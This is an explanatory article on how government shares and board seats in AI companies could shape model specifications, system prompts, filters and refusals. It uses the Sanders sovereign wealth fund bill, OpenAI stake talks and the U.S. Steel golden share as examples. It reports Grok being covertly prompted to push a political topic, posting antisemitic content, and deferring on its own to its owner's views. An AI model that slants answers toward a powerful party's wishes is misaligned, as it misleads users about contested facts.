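# Government board seats in AI companies and their influence on model specifications and refusals

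## How a decision in the boardroom reaches a model's answers

A government can own part of an AI company, as it can an oil company or a railway, and its shares may give it a say over who sits on the board. In 2026 American politicians and at least one AI company proposed that the United States take such stakes in the leading AI developers. A public shareholder is the government itself, or a fund or agency that holds the shares for it, and a government-appointed director is a board member chosen by that shareholder. As far as outsiders know, no Western developer of frontier models has such a director. How one could affect a chatbot's answers depends on how AI companies work internally, and the best other evidence is what governments have done with shares and board seats in other firms.

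Much of the worry concerns refusals, in which a model declines all or part of a request because of how its developer trained or instructed it. Few people mind when a chatbot won't explain how to grow a pathogen, but more object when it won't describe a massacre that a government would like forgotten, or won't name a head of state in a list of people who spread false claims. Directors don't write these answers. A board's decision reaches them through several layers of text, training and software, and different people control each layer.

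### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model will continue a bomb recipe as readily as a sonnet. It learns to refuse in the next stage, post-training. The developer shows the model sample conversations with good answers, then lets it generate many answers of its own, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The scorers may be people or other models working from written rules. If they score a polite refusal above the recipe, the model starts to decline such requests, along with many others that nobody ever scored. The finished model contains no list of banned questions, so nobody can remove a refusal by deleting an entry.

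Scorers need a standard to judge answers against. A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave; some labs call theirs a constitution. The alignment target is broader and covers the values, priorities and chain of authority that the developer wants training to give the model. The two overlap but aren't identical, since companies also keep detailed internal policies that they don't publish.

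The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in five levels according to their source (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. System rules also come only from OpenAI, but the company can vary them between products. The remaining levels, in descending order, are instructions from developers (businesses that build on the model), instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. One root rule bars the model from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, though it may still write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses everybody. Another political rule, that the model should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive, is only a guideline. OpenAI's example is a question about Tiananmen Square,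 and an answer that declines by citing the limits of the chatbot's "current scope" counts as a violation.

No level of authority in the Model Spec belongs to a shareholder or a director, so a director's wishes can reach the model only as instructions from OpenAI. A government can also influence answers through the law. Under the October 2025 text, the model must operate within applicable local law, and where a law forces it to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. No such duty of disclosure applies to a government shareholder's private preferences. The closest thing to a barrier is OpenAI's promise, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment is public, but OpenAI can amend it.

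OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. The new version, which OpenAI presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It keeps the chain of command in revised form. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes line by line and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

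According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's model Claude. It relies more on explained values than on ranked rules. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct it, but it need not take an active part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even when its principal hierarchy (the ranked parties whose instructions count, with Anthropic at the top) directs it to. On paper, Claude could therefore refuse an order from the top of the company. The January 2026 text does not specify who at Anthropic must approve an amendment, which is presumably the first thing a new director would ask. Anthropic also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, and critics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's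 new constitution in latest article* found it unclear what sources those draw on or how they rank against one another.

Changing a system prompt is faster than training a model. The prompt is a set of instructions that the developer feeds to the chatbot ahead of the user's messages. According to Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI quoted in Fortune (2025), companies like system prompts because a new one can alter behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of one of its models to make it more conversational (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Most users never see the prompt. As of May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had published theirs (*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*).

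Companies also use filters, separate programs that check the user's request or the model's draft and block what they classify as dangerous or forbidden. Engineers can adjust a filter without changing the model. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

The usage policy is a set of contract terms governing what customers may do with a model, which the company enforces by warning customers or closing accounts. It can differ from the Spec on the same subject. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model will write a campaign speech on request, but OpenAI's usage policies at the time forbade customers to use it for political campaigning or lobbying, including political messaging at scale. A government that disliked a certain use could therefore press for a change in the contract terms without changing the model's answers.

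The timings in this table are rough, and vary by company.

| Layer | Who can change it | How long a change takes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Policy and research staff, with sign-off from several departments | Weeks to draft; no effect until training follows | The full text, where the company publishes one |
| Post-training | Research teams | Days for a small adjustment, months for a new model | Only the resulting answers |
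| System prompt | Any engineer with access | Minutes to hours | The text at a few companies, nothing at most |
| Filters | Safety engineers | Hours to days | Almost nothing |
| Usage policy | Lawyers and policy staff | From the date the company announces | The full text, though little about enforcement |

The number of people involved in a change matters as much as its speed. Changing a system prompt may need one executive and one engineer. In contrast, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI describes this process as a way to raise quality, but it also means that many employees would see an improper request to rewrite a political rule, and the public could then compare the new wording with the old. Any part of the Spec can still change, and OpenAI announced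 at least five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026.

### What a board does, and four ways for a shareholder to act

Company law puts the board of directors in charge of a company, and the board delegates nearly all of the work to managers. It keeps the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, set that person's pay, and approve the budget, large deals and the issue of new shares. In an AI company, the board or a special committee of it may also approve major deployment decisions, such as whether to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or sell it to a given customer. Boards meet a few times a year and read papers that managers have prepared. Directors rarely edit documents, and most colleagues would find it odd if one proposed edits to a system prompt.

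Dismissal is the strongest of those powers, but it has limits. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Every director, whoever nominated them, also owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company as a whole and its shareholders. A government-appointed director who pushes for gentler answers about a minister because the minister asked appears to breach that duty. If the same director argues that the present answers will lose the company its government contracts, the argument is at least about the company's interest, and a court would be slow to second-guess it. Fiduciary duty is therefore probably better at stopping directors from openly following a government's orders than from presenting those orders as good for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic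 are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and this widens the range of arguments a director can make in good faith.

A public shareholder can act on a company by a vote, a veto, an appointment or a private request.

Shareholder votes are the most visible of these channels of influence and the weakest. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter. In the United States they generally cannot pass binding instructions on how managers should run the business, so they won't vote on whether a chatbot should discuss abortion. A government with a tenth of the votes also can't pass a resolution alone, though it may tip a close vote.

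A veto requires a contract or a charter clause under which certain decisions, called reserved matters, need a named shareholder's consent. A golden share is a special share that carries such rights however little of the company its owner holds. Reserved matters usually include decisions such as moving the headquarters or selling a factory, but the parties could in principle add the release of a new model or an amendment to its specification. A shareholder can use a veto only to block a decision, not to write a rule. However, managers may offer a rule in exchange for the shareholder's consent to a release worth billions of dollars.

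One government-appointed director on a board of nine loses any vote in which the other eight agree on the opposite side, but still receives board papers and early notice of plans, and can question the chief executive in front of colleagues. The seat matters most when the board is split or is choosing a new chief executive. The choice of chief executive can settle hundreds of later decisions on prompts, filters and training that never come back to the board.

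A government official can make a private request by telephone or in a remark after a meeting. The request needs no majority and is not recorded in minutes. The recipient knows what the official could do with a vote, a veto or a board seat, and that the same government awards contracts and opens investigations. Such a request can be proper. For example, a ministry may have found that a model gives dangerous medical advice and want it fixed. Outsiders rarely see these requests, and proper and improper ones look alike to them.

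Of these routes, the fastest is a private request to the chief executive, who has an engineer change the system prompt. That could take an afternoon, while a formal vote to rewrite the specification would take months and leave a public record.

### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

Something close to that shorter path happened publicly in 2025, without any government involvement. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded and controlled, posts public replies on Musk's social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025, users discovered that a line in the system prompt had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and reversed the change.

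At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X. xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, calls the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's internal policies. The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok brought it up in replies to unrelated questions for several hours that Wednesday. The editor presumably meant to slant only Grok's answer on that topic, and the unrelated replies exposed the change. Users noticed before the company explained what had happened, which it did on 16 May, according to The Decoder (2025).

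xAI never named the person responsible. It conceded that the edit had bypassed its review process and promised three fixes, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists: publish the system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that automated systems miss.

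In July, by contrast, Musk pushed openly for changes to Grok. He had complained for weeks that it was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July, according to PolitiFact, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users would notice. Over that holiday weekend, xAI added lines to the prompt that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them.

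Grok's answers changed within days. The New York Times put political questions to successive versions, and according to The Decoder's summary, by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, above all on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. So a few easily written sentences of plain English shifted a good part of the model's politics but didn't change some of the leanings it had from training.

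Late on 7 July, an update went live in software that feeds Grok its instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed Grok's subsequent behavior to deprecated instructions that the update had accidentally restored. Those instructions affected how Grok treated posts by X users. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok drew on existing posts even where they contained extremist views, and that it publicly praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. The code ran for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant to user prompts.

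It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was due to the accident and how much to the deliberate new lines, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming the accident. But after the antisemitic posts, the company removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in service, which suggests it did not think the line was harmless.

Another episode followed a few days later with the next model, Grok 4. Users who asked for its opinion on a contested subject could watch it search the web for Musk's views, and its displayed reasoning on one immigration question began with such a search. No instruction told it to do this, and The Decoder points out that the system prompt called for sources representing all parties and stakeholders. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but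 that it was an xAI product, so it searched for the views of xAI or Musk to align with the company. Engineers then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to stem from independent analysis. If xAI's account is right, a model can come to defer to a powerful figure behind its developer without anybody asking for it. A government that became a prominent owner of an AI company might get some of the same deference without requesting it, though nobody has tested this.

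Grok is good evidence of how quickly a model's answers can be changed and how few people it takes. In May, one person with access was enough. In July, Musk's wishes reached the prompt within days of the announcement and the answers almost immediately. Grok is much weaker evidence of what directors can do. Musk ran the company as well as controlling it, and a government-appointed director with one vote among nine has far less standing with the engineers. The May edit may not have come from the top. The changes were also easy to detect because Grok's mistakes were grotesque and its replies were public. A prompt that made a chatbot slightly vaguer about one ministry in private conversations could run for a long time before anyone compared answers and noticed.

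### Why an order can go wrong in training

A director who wanted a lasting change would have to change the model's training, not just its prompt, and the gap between the written rule and the model's behaviour is wider there. OpenAI aims to write its Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it gives four reasons why behaviour departs from the text. Training may lag behind a new rule. It can accidentally produce behaviour that contradicts a rule. It can't cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will produce. And a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

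The gap between OpenAI's Spec and its models' behavior can be roughly measured. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, the developer has ordered the chatbot to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three; anything other than one haiku fails. A grading model with access to the Spec scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passed if the median was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, from 2024, passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking, from 2025, passed 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model compared, passed 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests don't reflect how often each situation arises in real use, and part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules. On the other hand, the tests used everyday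 requests that weren't designed to trick the models, and OpenAI wrote the Spec, trained the models and created the tests.

Political rules may be among the harder ones to train into a model. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six companies followed their developers' own published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. These models are now old and the exact figures are dated, but a director should still expect a model to follow some rules better than others, even when the rules cover similar subjects in the same document.

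Small adjustments also have side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model adjusted to improve the length of answers, not to change their content, and withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. If a board told staff to make a model "less hostile to the government", they would have to turn that phrase into examples and scores. The trained model might then soften its criticism of every government, become vague about court rulings, or show no change on the one subject the government's director cared about. The engineers would learn which only by testing it afterwards.

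Outsiders would find it even harder to trace a slanted answer to its cause. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish a specification should also describe how they make models follow it and report how closely the models do. Without such reports, a reader can see that a slanted answer breaks the published rule but cannot tell whether it came from an ordinary training failure or from an order that someone carried out.

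## The 2026 proposals for US public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most detailed plan for putting government-appointed directors on the boards of American AI companies on 18 June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the federal government would take a 50% stake in every large AI company and use its votes to fill as many board seats as it could. President Trump and OpenAI have both favored much smaller stakes, but neither has published terms, so only the Sanders bill is specific enough to show how a public shareholder might influence a model's rules.

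### How the government would get half the shares

The bill is structured as a tax that companies pay in stock. Existing owners keep their shares, and the company issues new ones to the Treasury. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, giving the government half of the 200. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, uses this example in *An End to AI Competition?* to show how existing owners lose out. An investor with 10 shares would still have 10, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%.

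Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number, so the public stake could not fall below half. The stake could rise if the company bought back private shares. For example, if it bought back 25 of the 100 private shares, the government would own 100 of the remaining 175, or 57%. A company that underpaid the tax would owe enough extra stock to bring the government's stake to 60%.

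The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill defines AI business broadly: data centers, the chips and servers that fill them, advanced robotics, and the development, distribution or sale of any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify, and so would chipmakers that have no role in deciding what models refuse. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would get 90 days to split off the AI part, and only that part would be taxed.

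This separation rule bars a covered company from sharing a director with any entity that is not itself a covered AI company. Read literally, it would require an outside director who also sits on the board of a bank or a hospital to give up one of the two seats. Some AI company board seats could therefore become vacant before the government cast a vote, while it was looking for seats to fill.

Opponents doubt that Congress could do any of this. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who regards the tax as plain confiscation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose academic proposal Sanders adapted, reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the Supreme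 Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. That precedent supports their argument about the form of payment, but it doesn't settle whether a tax can take half of a company and half of the votes that control it.

### The commissioners and the directors they would choose

The shares would go into a fund, and a new body inside the Treasury Department, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote them. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate majority leader would supply the names for four seats: the chair and the members for labor, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The speaker of the House would supply the names for the other three: the vice-chair and the members with experience in fund management and in privacy. At most four members could belong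 to one party.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, described the nominees as coming from a list of bipartisan names, but the bill's text gives minority leaders no list of their own. The majority leader or speaker must consult a committee's senior minority member on five of the seats, and need not consult anybody on the chair and vice-chair. A party that held the White House and both chambers could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with sympathetic independents. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also describes the AI seat as one for AI safety expertise, but anyone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems would qualify under the bill's text.

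Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve to protect it from political pressure. But the Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, which makes it hard for one president to choose them all. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and because the bill doesn't stagger them, one president and one Congress could pick the whole first commission.

The commissioners would choose "qualified individuals", a term the bill does not define, and use the fund's votes to elect them to company boards. The commissioners would not serve on the boards themselves. The elected directors must advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Ordinarily, a director who knowingly put such a goal ahead of the company's interest would risk a lawsuit for breach of fiduciary duty.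 The bill makes the five goals a proper purpose even when pursuing them costs the company and its other shareholders money. Nobody could sue the fund's directors for advancing these goals, or challenge a board's decision on that ground. American Action Forum reads this as protecting private directors who vote the same way.

The immunity covers only complaints that somebody advanced the bill's five goals. A director who urged the company to have its chatbot answer more gently about a cabinet minister would not obviously be advancing any of them, and shareholders could still sue. But a request that the chatbot refuse questions about a vaccine's side effects, or about where a protest will gather, could pass as public safety, which the bill doesn't define. The same goal would support stricter refusals on growing pathogens, and a court would have trouble distinguishing those from the other two.

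Most of the bill's safeguards concern the commissioners. The president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though whether such limits still bind a president is a separate legal question. Commissioners must sell any holdings in covered companies. They can't have worked for one in the two years before their appointment or join one within five years of leaving. In their first two years, they must recuse themselves from decisions that uniquely affect a former employer of theirs or of their close family. The commission must publish its shareholder votes every quarter, and it may not use its rights to coordinate the conduct of competing companies.

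Almost none of these rules apply to the directors. They don't have to sell their shares, and nothing stops the commission from dropping a director who shows too much independence. The reporting requirement also leaves them out, apparently because of a drafting error. The bill bars anyone who sits on a covered company's board from serving as a commissioner, but then requires a yearly report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors". Read literally, that report would cover nobody. The quarterly record lists the fund's votes as a shareholder but not what its directors do in board meetings. Neither document would show that a director had spoken privately to the chief executive about a system prompt.

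The text has no clause protecting model content or technical judgment. Public broadcasters often have a firewall, a legal rule that bars owners, ministers or funders from directing editorial or technical decisions. A similar rule could have barred the commission and its directors from asking for changes to particular answers. The nearest substitute is the ban on coordination. If the commission pushed every company towards the same refusals, one of them could argue that the commission was coordinating how rivals compete. American Action Forum doubts that anybody could enforce the ban when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals.

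### What 50% and 5% amount to in votes

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the op-ed that previewed the bill, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be far more than half of the board.

Not all shareholders vote. If the fund owns half of a company and casts all of its votes, while private holders cast 80% of theirs, the fund has 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 55.6%. Most American companies don't allocate board seats in proportion to votes, so the fund could use that majority to win every seat up for election. Private holders could prevent this only by casting all of their votes against the fund, which would produce a tie.

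Mergers and changes to the company's charter are harder to pass. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires approval from a majority of all shares, not just a majority of those voted. With exactly half the shares, the fund could block such a change alone but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

With a 5% stake and the same turnout, the government would cast 5 votes for every 76 cast by private holders, or about 6.2% of the total. Its votes would decide a contest only if private holders split more evenly than about 53 to 47.

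These sums assume that every share carries one vote, which isn't true of Anthropic. According to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The Sanders bill covers special shares like the founders' by requiring a company to hand over new stock "by class", in exact proportion to what already exists, whatever its charter says about issuing more. Anthropic would therefore have to create a second founder share and give it to the Treasury.

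Two shares can't each carry 50.1% of the vote, so presumably the founders and the fund would split it, with 25.05% each. The fund's half of the ordinary shares would carry another 24.95%, giving it exactly 50% of all votes. If the founders voted and other private holders cast 80% of their votes, the fund would have about 52.6% of the votes cast. The founders would lose their majority, and the government would have a majority of the votes cast on most questions.

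Anthropic's trust might resist government control better. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust's power came from a special class of stock that only it held. If that is still true, the fund would get half of this class too, and neither side could outvote the other. Directors normally stay in office until they are replaced, so the government could block the trust's new candidates for those seats but couldn't install its own. If the trust's power comes from a contract instead, the bill wouldn't affect it, because the tax applies only to stock. The fund could then win only the minority of seats that other shareholders elect, and its directors would need votes from the trust's directors to replace a chief executive.

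### The smaller stakes that Trump and OpenAI have discussed

The idea of a voluntary stake predates the bill. According to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By June, officials were discussing a plan for the companies to give up some shares voluntarily.

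On 5 June, Trump publicly took up the idea, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that it was almost "a partnership with the American public" and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He didn't mention votes or board seats in these remarks. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Vice President JD Vance later said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

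At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. A person familiar with the talks, cited in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), called them very preliminary. GeekWire (2026) valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. OpenAI wanted the other labs to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. The Sanders bill's findings quote an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund as support, but a source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

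No public account of the offer specifies what voting rights the 5% would carry. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and legally controls it. The company might have to renegotiate the foundation's rights to make room for the government (The Next Web, 2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a deal between Trump and Altman to produce non-voting shares or a contractual claim on revenue. They object that this administration or the next could undo such a contract without the public having any say.

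Even a non-voting stake would change the government's interests. In July 2026, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios observed that a government with 5% of the company would have a vested interest in that decision. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. A 5% stake could therefore speed up a release even if no director asked for it.

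Neither plan seems to have advanced much by early December 2026. When the bill's text came out, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unnumbered and unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's offer would probably need an act of Congress too, according to Axios. The government took its shares in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but has no equivalent for AI labs. No agreement with OpenAI has become public. The last substantial reports of the talks date from the summer, so the talks may have stalled or may be continuing in private.

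### The dispute over speech

Much of the opposition to these plans is about cronyism and lost innovation, and would apply equally to public ownership of a steel company. Several critics also argued that a government with shares in AI companies would end up shaping chatbots' answers.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned of "corporate-government fusion" and predicted that the resulting AI would "curate reality" and enforce ideological conformity, in a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial news company, wrote that AI companies are often speech platforms and that politics was alarmingly likely to infect their output. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects decisions about model design, content policies and acceptable outputs to become political. The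 International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* adds that future administrations would inherit the same influence, and calls the plan a "First Amendment tripwire".

None of these critics explains how a shareholder's wishes would affect a model, and their most worrying examples don't involve shares. R Street cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over war coverage and late-night hosts' jokes. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the Pentagon, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product. In both cases, officials used powers they already had as regulators or customers. Supporters of public ownership could fairly answer that a government doesn't need to own a company to censor it. R Street does cite one example of ownership, in which the administration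 used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. That pressure was over jobs, and R Street is making a reasonable guess that ownership would also influence chatbots' answers.

Huddleston and DeHaven offer a better reason why shares would still matter. A president could put political pressure on a company and present it as stewardship of the public's investment. This pressure would be harder to recognize than a threat to revoke a license, because large shareholders routinely question companies. They also argue that people who design AI systems have free speech rights in their design choices. Another legal question is whether a half-public company would itself become a state actor, a body that the Constitution binds as part of the government.

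Sanders starts from the opposite danger, that a few private owners already decide how these models behave. He told reporters that the public needs the ability to "stand up and say no". Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point out that voters have no say in whether a company's models favor engagement over accuracy. They want public representatives on the board who could overturn an order to produce misleading AI content and dismiss managers who persisted. Musk's changes to Grok, which they don't cite, are an example of a private owner changing how a model behaves.

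Such a director would have the influence over output that the critics fear, and Wilkins and Tucker accept that it could be misused. A government loyal to Trump, they write, might push boards to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation. That might curb misuse of the votes, which the Sanders bill would publish anyway, but it would do little about private requests to managers. Jacobin (2026), a socialist magazine, is more skeptical, and calls it close to "pure fantasy" to assume that state ownership will make AI reflect the popular will.

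The critics' best reply to the Grok example is competition. People who disliked Grok's new politics could switch to ChatGPT or Claude, and R Street treats a range of competing models as the main protection against concentrated power. Under the Sanders bill, a single commission would choose a majority of the directors at all of these companies, so it could in principle distort all their chatbots, while a private owner with odd views can distort only one. The only restraint on the commission would be a weak ban on coordination. This seems to be the strongest argument against the bill, but it is much weaker against a 5% stake without votes.

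Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but would pursue them separately, using taxes to raise money and a publicly run model to influence the industry. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public servants and university researchers built with licensed data on public supercomputers. Private companies would have to match or beat such a model to win customers. Sanders and Schneier expect government ownership to weaken public influence over the industry, because the government would remove regulations to raise the value of its shares.

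As evidence, they cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but, they argue, hasn't made those companies greener. Wilkins and Tucker cite the same fund as a success, because it votes to limit executive pay and the Norwegian government has told it to press companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Both accounts may be right, since the fund could press oil companies to cut emissions without succeeding. Neither article names a company that changed course because of the fund.

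Ten days before the bill appeared, Nathan Sanders and Schneier warned that managers of public funds tend to put returns first, as pension funds must. The bill partly addresses this concern, since the commission's five goals include solvency but not returns. However, it would also authorize spending 5% of the fund's value each year, which the senator estimates would at first pay each American about $1,000. Voters might resent a commission that reduced that payment by holding back a profitable model.

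Nathan Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus, a public model, doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance. If few people use it, it puts little pressure on ChatGPT. A public body would also have to write a public model's specification and decide what the model refuses, with no private managers in between. An August 2026 follow-up, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would put those two companies under public control if they failed financially and turn them into national labs. The best defense of the original plan is that nobody would have to use the public model. If officials slanted its answers, people could compare them with answers from chatbots made by private companies in which the government held no shares.

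## The US government's veto over U.S. Steel and its passive stake in Intel

The Trump administration has tried two ways of holding shares in American companies. At U.S. Steel, it has one share that pays nothing but lets it veto ten kinds of decision. At the chipmaker Intel, it agreed in August 2025 to take almost 10% of the company and promised to vote those shares as the board recommends. Either set of terms could be a template for a government stake in an AI lab, such as the 5% of OpenAI under discussion in 2026.

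### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Governments that privatized state companies sometimes kept a golden share to block a few decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales as European examples. The US government got its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel.

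President Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds. Trump reopened the review and approved the deal on 13 June, subject to a national security agreement with the companies. The power to set such conditions comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which covers foreign acquisitions of American businesses. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that the share is legally sound, partly because courts can't review a president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security. But Section 721 would be little help to a president who wanted a veto over an American AI lab with no foreign buyer. The lab would have to agree to the veto, or the president would need another legal power.

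The full security agreement is unpublished, but U.S. Steel wrote the vetoes into its corporate charter and filed the charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government holds the only share of Class G preferred stock. The law firm Cravath, citing press reports, says the government can't sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it. The share's holder may appoint one independent director. According to an unnamed source in Fortune (2025), the president can also veto the choice of the other two independent directors.

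Article VI of the charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, contains the reserved matters. U.S. Steel needs written consent for each of these:

| Decision | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Amending the charter, with one exception | No end date |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the US | No end date |
| Reducing or delaying promised investment | No end date |
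| Closing, idling or selling a plant | 18 June 2027 for Granite City Works, 18 June 2035 for the others |
| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade actions | No end date |
| Making a major purchase of a US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | No end date |
| Letting its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index | No end date |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
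| Cutting employees' base pay | 18 June 2030 |
| Materially changing where it gets steel and raw materials in the US, unless the change benefits the company or its customers | No end date |

Any such act without consent is void from the start, so a buyer who acquired a mill that way would not legally own it.

The clause on trade actions (presumably cases against foreign imports) requires the company to get consent for anything other than what the Treasury and Commerce departments recommend. Unlike the other clauses, it therefore lets officials choose the policy themselves, not just veto the company's choice.

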